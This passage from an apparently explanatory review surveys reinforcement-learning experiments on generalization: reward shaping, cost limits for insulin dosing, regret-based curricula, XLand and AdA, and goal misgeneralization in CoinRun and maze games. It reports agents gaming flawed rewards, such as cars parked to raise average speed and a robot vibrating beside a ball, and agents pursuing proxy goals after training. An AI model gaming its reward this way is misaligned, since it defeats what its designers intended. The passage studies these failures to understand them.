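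The full method also compresses the queue lengths before passing them to the network, for example by taking logarithms. Queues of 10 and 10,000 become inputs of about 2.4 and 9.2, so an extreme queue produces a less unfamiliar input. In a harder problem with unreliable connections, compression without shaping left the system unstable, while shaping without compression did much worse than the two combined.

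The results from Pavse and colleagues suggest that a well-chosen cost can also stop an agent from drifting into states it doesn't know how to handle. This helps only when the agent's own actions lead it into unfamiliar states. The researchers did not test a finished policy in different queueing networks, so the results aren't evidence of transfer between environments.

### More capable agents and flawed rewards

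A reward function can also leave out something the designer cares about. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on such proxy rewards and then scored them on the true objective. They built nine proxies across four simulators, covering road traffic, a COVID outbreak, insulin treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. They kept each proxy fixed and made the agent more capable, mainly by enlarging its network.

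In one traffic task, the true objective was a short average commute, and the proxy was a high average speed. The agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. Agents with small networks merged these cars and slowed the other traffic a little. Agents with larger networks kept their cars parked on the slip road, so the many cars already on the motorway never had to slow down. Average speed rose, but the average commute got longer because the parked cars never reached their destinations.

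Five of the nine proxies led to a policy with a low true reward. In four of these, the true reward dropped suddenly once the network reached a certain size. In Riverraid, the true reward rose early in training and then declined while the proxy kept improving. More precise actions in the traffic simulator and better information in the COVID simulator also lowered the true reward, without clearly raising the proxy.

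Greater capability sometimes increased the true reward. In another Riverraid task, the proxy rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. More capable agents scored more points because they flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints.

All these tests took place in the simulators where the agents had trained, so they don't measure transfer. They are still relevant to it, because how well a proxy matches the true objective depends on which states the agent visits. Pan and colleagues found that the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most cases, but less so for trained agents than for agents near the start of training. The parked cars were familiar to the agent by the end of training, but the designer hadn't had them in mind when choosing average speed as the reward. A new environment could likewise lead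 an agent to states where a previously adequate proxy is misleading, even if the agent is no more capable than before.

### Cost limits on new patients

A designer can have the agent maximize its expected return while keeping its expected total cost below a limit d, instead of choosing a fixed penalty weight for harm. One common method still subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, but it raises λ when the cost exceeds the limit during training and lowers λ when the cost is below it. The designer doesn't have to guess the right λ, but the limit applies only to the average cost in the training environments.

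Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether policies trained this way remain safe for new patients. In their diabetes simulator, an agent recommends insulin doses and meals. They trained eight algorithms with cost limits on one simulated patient for each combination of three age groups and three forms of the disease and treatment, then tested the policies on nine other patients. The patients differ in traits the agent can't observe directly, such as insulin sensitivity. Kwon and colleagues evaluated the policies with clinical measures rather than relying on the shaped reward and cost. The main measures were the share of time that blood glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL and an index of dangerously low or high values.

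On the training patients, seven of the eight algorithms met the targets of more than 80% of the time in range and a risk index below 5. On the new patients, none did. The time in range for these seven fell from between 83% and 89% to between 74% and 78%. A typical loss of about 10 points means roughly two and a half more hours outside the range every day. (The eighth algorithm managed 37% on the training patients and 39% on the new ones, so it had no generalization gap and was useless for both.)

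The choice of algorithm mattered less on new patients. The best and worst of the seven were 6.6 points apart in training and 3.6 points apart afterwards, which suggests that enforcing a limit better in training does little to prevent the decline on new patients. The experiment shows that meeting a limit for one patient doesn't guarantee meeting it for others, but it had no comparison group without a cost limit, so we can't tell whether the limit made transfer better or worse. The tests also lasted seven simulated days, while the training episodes lasted one. If the results for the training patients come from shorter runs, the longer tests could explain some of the decline.

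The same dose may be safe for one patient and dangerous for another with the same current readings, just as the slippery shortcut looked like a dry one. Kwon and colleagues therefore added a safety filter that uses a patient's history to predict glucose levels for up to two hours after each candidate action. The filter discourages actions that it predicts will lead to unsafe levels, without changing the policy.

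The filter raised the time in range by 13 to 14 points for two of the stronger algorithms in patients with type 2 diabetes and an insulin pump. Across all eight algorithms, the average gain was 7.8 points for these patients, 4.5 for those with type 1 diabetes and 4.4 for those with type 2 diabetes and no pump. The filter is a form of adaptation because it uses data from the new patient. It also relies on its predictions, which Kwon and colleagues warn could be wrong after an unannounced meal or during acute stress.

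Theory offers a limit on how quickly safety can deteriorate. According to a lemma in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if the dynamics and the safety cost change smoothly with the context, then

probability of a violation ≤ α + Lδ.

Here α is the probability in the original context, δ is the size of the change in context and L measures how sensitive safety is to such changes. With α = 0.02, L = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the upper bound is 7%, though the real probability may be much lower. The bound would be hard to apply in the diabetes example, because nobody tells the agent how much a new patient's metabolism differs from the training patient's.

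### Rewards and costs as inputs

In the experiments described so far, the reward affected the policy only through training. Byrd, Blevins and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as Observation*, instead built a policy whose only inputs are its rewards and actions. It receives no observations of the environment, so a change in appearance can't affect it. They trained such policies to steer a point, balance a pole and drive a simulated car. The policies worked without further training when the observations were completely different, for instance with new colours or 3D graphics. Byrd and colleagues also report transfer to a simulated household robot.

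The design of the reward matters during deployment here. A reward that rises as the agent approaches its target can guide it there, but a reward given only on arrival can't help it find the way. Someone also has to compute the reward in the new environment, which may require the information the agent lacks.

An agent can also receive the penalty for its actions as an input and train with several different penalties. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) trains an agent this way. The agent predicts quantities such as how many steps it will take and whether it will reach the goal, then multiplies each by its current reward and adds the results. A ten-step route to a goal worth 1 point has an undiscounted value of 0.8 when the penalty is 0.02 per step, and −1 when it is 0.2. As soon as the agent receives a new penalty, it can update the value without relearning what the route involves.

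This works for a new step cost but not for new dynamics, which change how many steps the route takes. The experiment used a grid where chance affects the result of each move. One version of the agent trained with step costs of 0.02 and 0.2 and a fixed step probability of 0.8. Another trained with step probabilities of 0.65 and 0.95 and a fixed step cost of 0.1. The tests varied both and gave the agents the correct values. The average error in predicted returns was 0.186 for the agent trained with varied costs, 0.263 for the one trained with varied dynamics, and 0.063 for the full method, which modelled variation in both. An agent trained with only one step probability has had no reason to learn how that probability affects returns, so giving it the new value helps little.

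## Experiments that change the training environments and their order

A designer can influence what an agent learns without changing the reward by changing the environments it trains in. The simplest way is domain randomization, which draws each parameter of the environment, such as the number of walls in a maze, from a fixed range at the start of every episode. The draws don't depend on the agent's performance, so the mix of environments stays the same throughout training.

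The difficulty is choosing the ranges. If they are too narrow, the test environment may fall outside them. If they are too wide, the agent may spend most of its time on environments that teach it nothing. Suppose an agent already solves 70% of randomly drawn mazes, and in another 25% a wall cuts off the goal. Only one episode in twenty then contains anything it could learn. (OpenAI's project on a robot hand that turns a Rubik's cube started with narrow ranges and widened them as the agent succeeded.)

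### Terrain in place of reward terms

An early experiment used varied environments to teach skills that designers might otherwise have tried to teach with reward terms. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017), Heess and colleagues trained simulated bodies, including a four-legged one and a humanoid, on randomly generated courses with hurdles, gaps and walls. They rewarded the agents mainly for moving forward. The agents learned to jump, crouch and turn, although no reward term was specific to those skills.

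An agent rewarded for speed can earn reward on flat ground with almost any gait. At a hurdle, an agent that keeps its feet low stops and earns nothing more, so an accidental hop immediately increases its reward. A designer could instead have added a bonus for lifting the feet, but the agent might then have hopped on the spot to collect the bonus, as the simulated bicycle rode in circles.

Heess and colleagues rewarded forward speed, which gives feedback at every step, unlike a reward for reaching the end of the course. They also penalized effort and gave the humanoid a bonus for every step on which it stayed up. The experiment therefore involved shaping, although it is sometimes taken to show that shaping is unnecessary. The order of the obstacles also mattered, as a two-legged walker learned faster when the hurdles rose gradually along the course than when high and low ones were mixed. Low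 hurdles partly serve the same purpose as a shaping term, because even a clumsy policy can get past them and earn some reward.

Heess and colleagues also tested whether the skills carried over to conditions the agents had not encountered in training, such as different friction and sloping ground. Policies trained on hurdles generally coped better than policies trained on flat ground with the same reward, so the difference came from the training terrain.

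### Choosing levels by regret

A curriculum can do better than random draws if it selects levels worth training on. Selecting levels by regret avoids impossible ones, whereas selecting those with the lowest return favors them, because impossible levels have the lowest return. Three invented mazes show the difference.

| Maze | Best possible return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already mastered | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
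| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long but solvable | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The best possible return is usually unknown, so practical methods have to estimate regret. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced a method called PAIRED, which uses a second agent for this. Its loop has four steps:

1. A generator network builds a maze by placing the walls, the start and the goal.
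2. Two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, each play the maze several times.
3. The program estimates the regret by subtracting the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best return.
4. The protagonist trains to raise its own return. The antagonist and the generator train to raise the estimated regret.

The generator gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both agents score 0 there. Once the protagonist has learned the easy mazes, the generator has to build harder ones to keep the difference between the agents' scores large. This produces a curriculum without anyone designing it. If training reaches an equilibrium, the generated mazes are the ones where the protagonist falls furthest short of the best policy. In the original experiments, PAIRED agents transferred to difficult new environments better than agents trained with domain randomization or with a generator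 rewarded only for making them fail.

PAIRED's regret estimate is accurate only when the antagonist performs close to optimally. If the best possible return in a maze is 0.6, but the antagonist gets 0.1 and the protagonist gets 0, PAIRED estimates a regret of 0.1 when the true regret is 0.6. Neither agent has learned to solve this maze, so the method can hardly distinguish it from an impossible one.

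Prioritized level replay, or PLR, needs neither a generator network nor a second agent. It draws levels at random and keeps the useful ones. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, used a version with an archive of 1,000 tasks. At each turn, the program does one of two things:

- With probability 0.8, it draws a new task and lets the agent play it without learning from it. It then scores the task. If the score is higher than the lowest in the archive, the new task replaces that one.
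- With probability 0.2, it picks a task from the archive and trains the agent on it. It favours tasks with high scores and tasks it hasn't used for a while, whose scores may be out of date.

The score stands in for regret. It is the average size of the agent's prediction errors,

|r + γV(s′) − V(s)|,

where V is the agent's own estimate of the return it will get from a state. Suppose an agent walks down a corridor expecting a return of 0.5, turns a corner and sees a dead end, where it expects only 0.1. With γ = 0.9 and no reward, the error is |0.09 − 0.5| = 0.41. A maze full of such surprises gets a high score. In a maze the agent knows well, or one where it rightly expects nothing, the errors are small.

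Jiang and colleagues found in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) that agents transferred better to unseen mazes when they trained only on the levels that the method had selected, even though this meant playing new levels without learning from them.

ACCEL, which Parker-Holder and colleagues introduced in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), adds one step to this loop. After the agent trains on a level from the archive, the program makes small random edits to that level, such as adding a wall or moving the goal, and keeps the edited level if it scores high enough. The archive can start with empty rooms and slowly fill with complicated mazes, because a small change to a level at the edge of the agent's ability often produces another such level. Agents trained this way on small grids could solve some unseen mazes of 51 × 51 squares.

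### Levels the agent solves half the time

Rutherford and colleagues (2024) checked whether these scores measure regret. In *No Regrets*, they report that the commonly used scores tracked the agent's success rate instead. The agent therefore spent much of its training on levels it had already mastered.

They proposed a simpler score for tasks that end in success or failure. At intervals, the program draws a large batch of random levels and lets the agent play each one several times. If the agent succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts, the level's score is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.9, and 0 at p = 0 or 1. The agent then trains on the highest-scoring levels, mixed with some random ones.

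The formula is the variance of an outcome that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which roughly measures how much a policy-gradient learner can learn from each attempt. At p = 0.5, a success is 0.5 better than the agent's average and a failure is 0.5 worse, so the learner gets information from every attempt about which actions helped. At p = 0.9, nine attempts in ten are only 0.1 better than average. If the agent always fails, every attempt has the same outcome, so the learner can't tell which actions were better.

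This score differs from regret on a solvable maze that the agent has never solved. Regret is high there, but p(1 − p) is 0, so the agent gets no extra practice on that maze until skills from other mazes produce a first success. That may be sensible, since practising a task without ever succeeding teaches little. Luck is a bigger problem. If a level has two identical doors, no sign and only one attempt, every policy succeeds half the time, so the level always gets the maximum score even though there is nothing to learn. PLR's prediction errors have the same weakness, since the outcome is unpredictable.

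The new score beat the regret-based methods in grid mazes and in a task where simulated robots navigated around obstacles. In the navigation task, the older methods did little or no better than domain randomization. So although PAIRED beat randomization in its original experiments, a regret-based curriculum won't necessarily do so in a new setting. Rutherford and colleagues' own method also relies heavily on randomly drawn environments, but it adds a way to discard most of them with little computation.

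Earlier guarantees described the agent that training would produce if it converged, but did not show that it would converge. In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025), Monette and colleagues changed the objective so that, under their assumptions, an algorithm provably converges.

### XLand

The largest early test of varied training was XLand, a family of 3D games that Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) built at DeepMind and described in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*. An XLand task has three parts:

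- The world is a floor plan with several heights and ramps between them, plus the starting positions of the players and of objects such as cubes and spheres. A 9 × 9 world has more than 10¹⁶ possible layouts.
- The game gives each player a goal. A program builds goals from simple relations (near, on, seeing, holding) and their opposites. One goal might be to hold a purple sphere while out of the opponent's sight.
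- The co-players are other policies, including ones that stand still, ones that act at random and earlier agents.

An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, and a player gets a reward of 1 for every step on which its goal is true. The agent sees a first-person image and its own goal, but not its reward or the other players' goals.

The main test set combines each of 1,678 world-game pairs with seven co-players, which makes 11,746 tasks. The training generator excludes these tasks but works much like the generator that made them, so most of the test tasks are new combinations of familiar parts. Stooke and colleagues also wrote 42 tasks by hand, some of which the generator could produce only very rarely or not at all.

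During training, a filter decides which generated tasks the agent practises. The agent and a policy that acts at random each play a proposed task ten times. The filter accepts the task if the agent rarely scores high but usually beats the random policy, and if the random policy does badly. Several agents train side by side with different thresholds for these tests, and the settings of the more successful agents gradually replace those of the others.

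Stooke and colleagues also changed the reward for the first two of their five generations of agents. Instead of the ordinary reward r, the agent earned |rₜ − rₜ₋₁|, which is 1 whenever its goal becomes true or stops being true. An agent told to put a sphere near a cube earns 1 each time it does so and 1 each time it moves the sphere away again. This taught the agents to manipulate objects, though in most tasks it would be a bad reward because it rewards undoing the work. The ordinary reward can discourage manipulation, because an agent that has met its goal risks losing reward by touching anything, and it can't see whether it is being rewarded. From the third generation, agents trained on the ordinary reward and started by imitating the best agent of the previous generation.

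| On the test set | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any reward at all | 91% | 95% |
| Score at the 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
| Median score | 79% | 112% |

A 10th-percentile score of 82% means that the agent reached at least 82% of a reference score in nine tenths of the games. The reference comes from the best mixture of previously trained agents, not from perfect play, so scores can exceed 100%. Stooke and colleagues examined the tasks in which the agent earned nothing and concluded that people couldn't solve them either. The agent scored in every other task, but this is a low standard because a single rewarded step out of 900 is enough.

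XLand's designers also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. In later training, removing the task filter lowered the 10th-percentile score by about 65%, and keeping the thresholds and other settings fixed instead of letting them evolve lowered it by about 20%. In early training, removing either the filter or the altered reward significantly reduced the number of tasks on which agents earned any reward, and agents with neither learned nothing useful. The agents needed a temporary reward to get started and then environments matched to their ability to become competent, so XLand, like the running experiment, doesn't show that rich environments make shaping unnecessary.

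### What the XLand agent had already met

The handwritten tasks are the best evidence of how the agent handled something new, provided we compare them with the training generator.

| Test | Familiar from training | New | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | Moving cubes, goals about floors, opponents | This pair of goals | Usually brought the cube home |
| Hide and seek | The goal of seeing another player | An opponent whose goal is to hide | Followed the opponent closely |
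| Goal changes mid-episode | Both goals separately | The change | Almost no loss |
| Object on a high floor without a ramp | Slabs, and a gadget that freezes objects in place | The missing ramp | Built a ramp in the episode described |
| Object across a chasm | Falling to a lower level | No way back up | Fell in and stayed there |
| Several high floors without ramps | Slabs and the gadget | The need for several ramps | Failed |

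In the most striking result, the agent made a ramp. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, then froze the slab there and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent may have been looking for a hidden ramp, or may have learned to throw objects around whenever it didn't know what to do. The second would be a useful habit but a much less specific skill than building ramps, and it would also explain why the agent failed when it needed several ramps.

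The chasm example is just as informative. Every region in the training worlds had a way out, so a fall delayed the agent briefly at most, and training gave it no reason to avoid falling. Adding any number of worlds from the same generator wouldn't have changed this.

On a selection of the handwritten tasks, further training raised the agent's reward from about 39% of the maximum conceivable reward to 77%. This training lasted 100 million steps per task, or about 30 minutes. An agent trained from scratch for the same time earned 9%.

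### The Adaptive Agent

Bauer and colleagues extended XLand so that an agent had to find out the rules of each task by experiment. Their Adaptive Agent, or AdA, plays the same task several times in a row. Each trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds, and then the world resets but the agent keeps its memory. Its network weights stay fixed during a test, so any improvement from one trial to the next comes from memory.

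The new element is the production rule. When a condition is true, such as a yellow sphere being near a black cube, the objects involved disappear and others may appear. To build a single-player task, the generator first samples a goal, then adds a chain of one to four rules that the agent has to trigger to produce the objects it needs. Next, it adds up to ten irrelevant objects and some dead-end rules, which can destroy something essential. Finally, it hides some or all of the rules from the agent.

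The main training pool held 25 billion tasks, made from 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games. The 1,000 test tasks came from the same generator but used world layouts and games that were not in the pool. Bauer and colleagues also wrote 30 single-player tasks by hand. In one of them, the agent must hold a black cube that doesn't exist at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube, and another destroys the objects needed to make it. AdA tries combinations in the first trials, then repeats the right one faster after finding it.

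AdA improved with more trials on more than 80% of the test tasks. It trained with at most six trials per task but also improved when given eight or thirteen. On the first trial, it did as well as an agent trained only on single trials, so learning to adapt did not reduce its zero-shot performance.

Bauer and colleagues compared variants of the agent to find out what produced this ability. They ran most variants only once, because they had seen little difference between runs.

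| What changed | Effect on unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| Curriculum | PLR and a filter like XLand's both far outperformed random draws. PLR did best, especially with many trials |
| Type of memory | An ordinary recurrent network did not adapt. Adding attention over past steps recovered most of the Transformer's performance |
| Length of memory, 600 to 4,200 steps | Longer was better, even when the whole episode already fitted |
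| Size of the Transformer, 6 to 265 million parameters | Larger was better, especially on the harder tasks and with more trials |
| Size of the task pool, 200 million to 25 billion | Larger was better, and a large network gained more than a small one |
| Up to 24 trials per task in training instead of 6 | The agent kept improving for longer |

These ingredients depend on each other. A Transformer with 265 million parameters trained from scratch did much worse than one with 23 million. The larger model overtook the smaller one only when it spent the first four billion steps of training partly imitating a small, already trained agent. Giving the agent a longer memory without adding more trials to training also didn't help it adapt over long sequences of trials, because it had never had to use the extra memory.

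The filter in these experiments worked much like the later p(1 − p) score. It rejected tasks in which the agent did well in more than five of ten attempts or in which its results did not vary. PLR's prediction errors needed more adjustment, because an agent that is still exploring makes large errors even if it is exploring well. Bauer and colleagues therefore scored each task only on its last trial.

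### How fast AdA learns compared with people

One hundred participants played the 30 handwritten tasks for comparison with AdA, after completing 23 practice tasks to learn the controls and the general rules of the game. Each participant played each handwritten task only once, with one, two, three, five or eight trials to attempt it. Both AdA and the participants improved with more trials, and on most tasks AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as the participants' did.

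AdA needed far more preparation than the human participants. It trained for 100 billion steps, which is over a century of play even at 30 steps per second. The participants had 23 practice tasks and what they already knew about objects. The result shows that an agent can learn to adapt quickly within a family of tasks, but learning to do so is still very slow. Lag may have lowered the participants' scores, so the comparison of speed is more reliable than the comparison of final scores.

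AdA's results on individual tasks again reflect what the generator produced. Dead ends, distracting objects and hidden rules, which seem new and difficult in the handwritten tasks, are standard parts of the training tasks. AdA had practised working out hidden rules throughout its training, though not those particular rules. In a task called Spacer Tool, the player has to use one object to move another, which almost never happens in training. People solved it, but AdA didn't. AdA solved some tasks that people didn't, which required precise control, a skill it had practised far more than the participants had.

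AdA generally did better after watching a trained agent play the first trial from a first-person view, even though it hadn't been trained with demonstrations. But in early tests with human demonstrations, it still failed at some tasks that were too different from its training tasks.

### Kinetix and generated worlds

*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) applies the same approach to two-dimensional physics, at a cost that more research groups can afford. Its generator joins circles and polygons into random machines with motors and thrusters. The goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one. After training on tens of millions of random levels, chosen with Rutherford and colleagues' p(1 − p) score, the agent solved some unseen levels designed by people without further training. When it trained further on a difficult level, it did much better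 than an agent that started from scratch, and it solved some levels that the other agent never solved.

Hand-designed and random levels in Kinetix use the same shapes, joints, physics and colour meanings, even when they look as different as a walking robot or a simple video game and a heap of polygons. Kinetix therefore tests whether an agent can control an unfamiliar machine made of familiar parts, but not whether it can work out a new kind of goal. It also doesn't settle the argument about shaping, because the agents received a bonus for bringing the green and blue shapes closer together.

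Researchers can now also replace the handwritten generator with a learned one. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, produces a world from a text description and lets a user or an agent move around in it. DeepMind has placed its game-playing agent SIMA 2 in such worlds, where it could follow instructions in surroundings that nobody had programmed. Learned generators greatly widen the range of possible environments, but they make the experiments harder to interpret. XLand's designers had written its generator, so they could say that no training world contained an inescapable pit. A learned generator has no written list of what its worlds can contain. It also lacks a reward function, so a person or another model has to judge whether the agent has reached its goal.

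### When the test environment is not the best place to train

Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Indoor-Training Effect* that training in the test environment isn't always best, even when the designer knows exactly what that environment will be. They named the effect after a tennis player who practises indoors and then does well outdoors in the wind.

Researchers built simple versions of PacMan, Pong and Breakout in which they could list every state and the probability of every transition. To make a noisy version of a game, they added random numbers to these probabilities, so that a move could occasionally lead to a state that the original rules made impossible. The program drew new noise before each game. One agent trained in the noisy version and another in the original, and both were tested in the noisy version. The researchers also varied the layouts and the behaviour of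 the ghosts and paddles, which gave 60 variants in all. In many variants, though not all, the agent trained without noise earned more reward in the noisy game than the agent trained with it.

The same thing happened with a more meaningful change. Agents trained against ghosts that moved at random did better against ghosts that could teleport than agents trained against the teleporting ghosts did.

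This doesn't contradict the theory, because the best possible policy for the noisy game can't be worse there than any other policy. The agents had 1,000 training episodes, and the question is which environment teaches them more in that time. Suppose two moves are worth 1.0 and 0.9 on average. Without noise, an agent can tell them apart after trying each one once. If noise with a standard deviation of 1 affects every result, it needs about 800 tries of each move before the difference is twice its standard error. If the better move is the same in both games, the quiet game is the more efficient place to find it. (This is one plausible explanation. Bono and colleagues did not test it directly.)

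Training without noise should fail when the noise exposes the agent to situations it would otherwise never meet. Bono and colleagues found some support for this. They compared which combinations of state and action the two agents had tried during training. In the variants where training in the test environment was better, the two agents had explored more different sets of combinations. (The paper also reports positive correlations between this difference and the advantage of training without noise, of 0.43 for PacMan and 0.26 for Pong. As defined, these point the opposite way from the comparison of averages, so one of the two must contain an error of sign or definition.)

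The main results come from table-based agents, which, unlike neural networks, carry nothing over to states they haven't visited. Bono and colleagues also ran tests with DQN but leave open whether their conclusions extend to deep reinforcement learning. *On Structured Domain Generation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bono, 2022) had reported a preliminary version of the effect in PacMan. There, people did worse than the agents when the game's transitions became noisy, the reverse of what Blüml and colleagues later found with their altered Atari games. Random jumps between states are equally strange to people and agents, while people can easily make sense of a frozen opponent or a recoloured boxer.

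## Experiments in which a capable agent pursues the wrong goal

Agents could not play some of the altered Atari games at all. In other experiments, agents kept their skill but used it to reach the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues produced this failure, called goal misgeneralization, by pairing the reward with another feature in every training level and separating the two in the test.

### The coin at the end of the level

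In one experiment, PPO agents trained on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million steps. As in the original game, only the coin earned a reward (10 points here). In the training levels, it was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test levels, it was placed at a random reachable location. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

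The reward was correct throughout, since agents never received it for reaching the end without the coin. But every training level had a coin at the end, so an agent that runs right and an agent that looks for the coin earned the same 10 points in the same levels. The platforms and enemies varied between levels, so the agents learned to get past obstacles. Because the coin was always at the end, the reward did not favor either policy.

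The agents might have learned to run right, or they might have learned to head for the tall wall at the end of the level. PPO trains a policy together with a critic, an output that estimates the return from each state, and Langosco and colleagues examined both. Over 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher near the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When they made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the policy continued through it in all 114 cases. The policy and the critic had learned different cues from the same rewards. An agent's "goal" in these experiments therefore describes where it goes, and the network need not contain anything that corresponds to that goal.

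An agent that ignores the coin still picks up many coins by accident, so the raw score can be misleading. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that the agent scored nearly the same when the coin was invisible. In the original experiment, the agents missed slightly fewer coins than they would have if the coins had been invisible, so the coin may have influenced them a little. An invisible-coin baseline is useful because Langosco and colleagues' formal definition requires a "low" reward in the new environment but, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, doesn't define "low".

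### Corners, keys and shields

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze game with the cheese always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese after training, the agent still went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a small region around the corner. Going to the corner now often earned no reward during training, but the agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

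In another game, the agent needed one key to open each chest, and only opening chests earned reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests. There, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display and left the remaining chests shut.

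Here the agent had learned to value a means to the reward. Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in a grid world where apples add a point, monsters subtract one, and shields add nothing but destroy a monster on contact. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them, so collecting shields made sense. In 200-step episodes, they often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which include some time without monsters, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

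An agent may keep pursuing the wrong goal even when it can observe its reward. In a 3D world, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, and it could often follow a partner that knew the order. Shah and colleagues replaced this partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent received its past reward as an input, so it could in principle have noticed the penalties. It followed the partner anyway and scored far below a random policy, whereas an agent that got stuck would have scored about zero.

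### Colour, shape and the random seed

In another maze experiment, an agent was trained to reach a yellow line placed at random, so it could not rely on position. It then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials (leaving out mazes where the red line blocked the way to the gem). Langosco and colleagues concluded that the agent had generalized by colour rather than shape. The training reward did not favour either feature, because every rewarded object was both yellow and a line.

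Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to find out where this preference came from. They first noticed that when the program shrank the image for the agent, the line vanished about half the time and the gem only about 20% of the time. They redrew the objects to remove this difference and simplified the mazes. Most of 100 new agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, many agents chose it, but others that differed only in their random seed chose the gem.

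The proposed explanation is that the agent receives the image as separate red, green and blue channels. A yellow line appears in both the red and the green channels, so an agent can learn to find it through either one. If it relies on red, a green line is hard for it to detect and it goes to the gem. If it relies on green, the green line looks like its old target. The random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels, determines which channel it uses. The channel explains only part of the behaviour. On black backgrounds, an agent's preference between red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line.

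Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency in their own mazes, where shape usually mattered more than colour. So neither preference is a general property of reinforcement learning. The agents' choices were also more orderly than the seed experiments might suggest. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach one kind of object, or one kind and then another, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. For each agent, they gave every object a score and assumed the probability of choosing one object over another depended only on the difference between the two scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 90% of the remaining pairs.

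Agents trained on one goal and then another also kept some preference for features of the first. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued it more and learned less about the second goal's new feature. Brown and Young explain this with a model that assigns a value to each feature and adjusts the values just enough to make the current goal attractive. In a simplified version, an object is attractive enough when its features' values add up to 1, and training divides any shortfall equally between the features.

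| Training | Red | Black | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then black diamond | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An agent trained on the red cross is already half attracted to a red diamond because of its colour, so the diamond shape gains only 0.25, compared with 0.5 when the diamond is black. The full model can also account for some features being easier to learn than others, and it predicted how agents behaved after kinds of training that Brown and Young had not used to fit it.

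### What this implies for shaping

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies, which are goals that correlate with the intended one, when the proxies are simpler or denser than the intended goal. Running right is simpler than reaching a coin because it doesn't require recognising the coin, and picking up keys is denser than opening chests because the agent succeeds at it more often. They compare this to people, who care more about food and love than about their number of descendants.

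If they are right, shaping terms deserve suspicion, because they are designed to be dense signals that correlate with the goal. Rewarding the agent for collecting keys would make the proxy part of the reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that in some environments, where the final goal is hard to reach often, even a small reward for an intermediate goal makes it optimal to stay there forever. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a football robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate. But these agents did what their reward encouraged, and the fault was already visible in training, so they don't show that a harmless shaping term makes goal misgeneralization more likely.

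Potential-based terms avoid that fault, which is why *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) uses them when studying a deliberately flawed reward. They may still leave the agent with a habit of collecting keys. Suppose the potential is 0.5 for each key the agent holds, a chest is worth 1, and there is no discounting. Picking up a key then earns 0.5, and opening a chest earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A key left over at the end subtracts 0.5, which cancels the bonus for picking it up. An agent that uses all its keys in the training levels never receives this penalty, so it has only ever gained by picking up keys.

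It is still unknown whether that would make an agent hoard more keys. Langosco and colleagues did not vary how dense the proxy was, and they suggest density only as a possible reason for the hoarding. A direct test would train two groups of CoinRun agents with the coin at the right-hand end, give one group a bonus for moving right, and then move the coin. A bonus for approaching the coin would be no safer in those levels, because the agent gets closer to the coin and the right-hand end at the same time. A shaping term could separate the two goals only if some training levels placed the coin elsewhere.

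### A little of the right variety

Changing the training levels is much more effective. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of them, the agents missed it far less often in the test, and raising that percentage helped further. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for agents to go on to collect coins placed anywhere.

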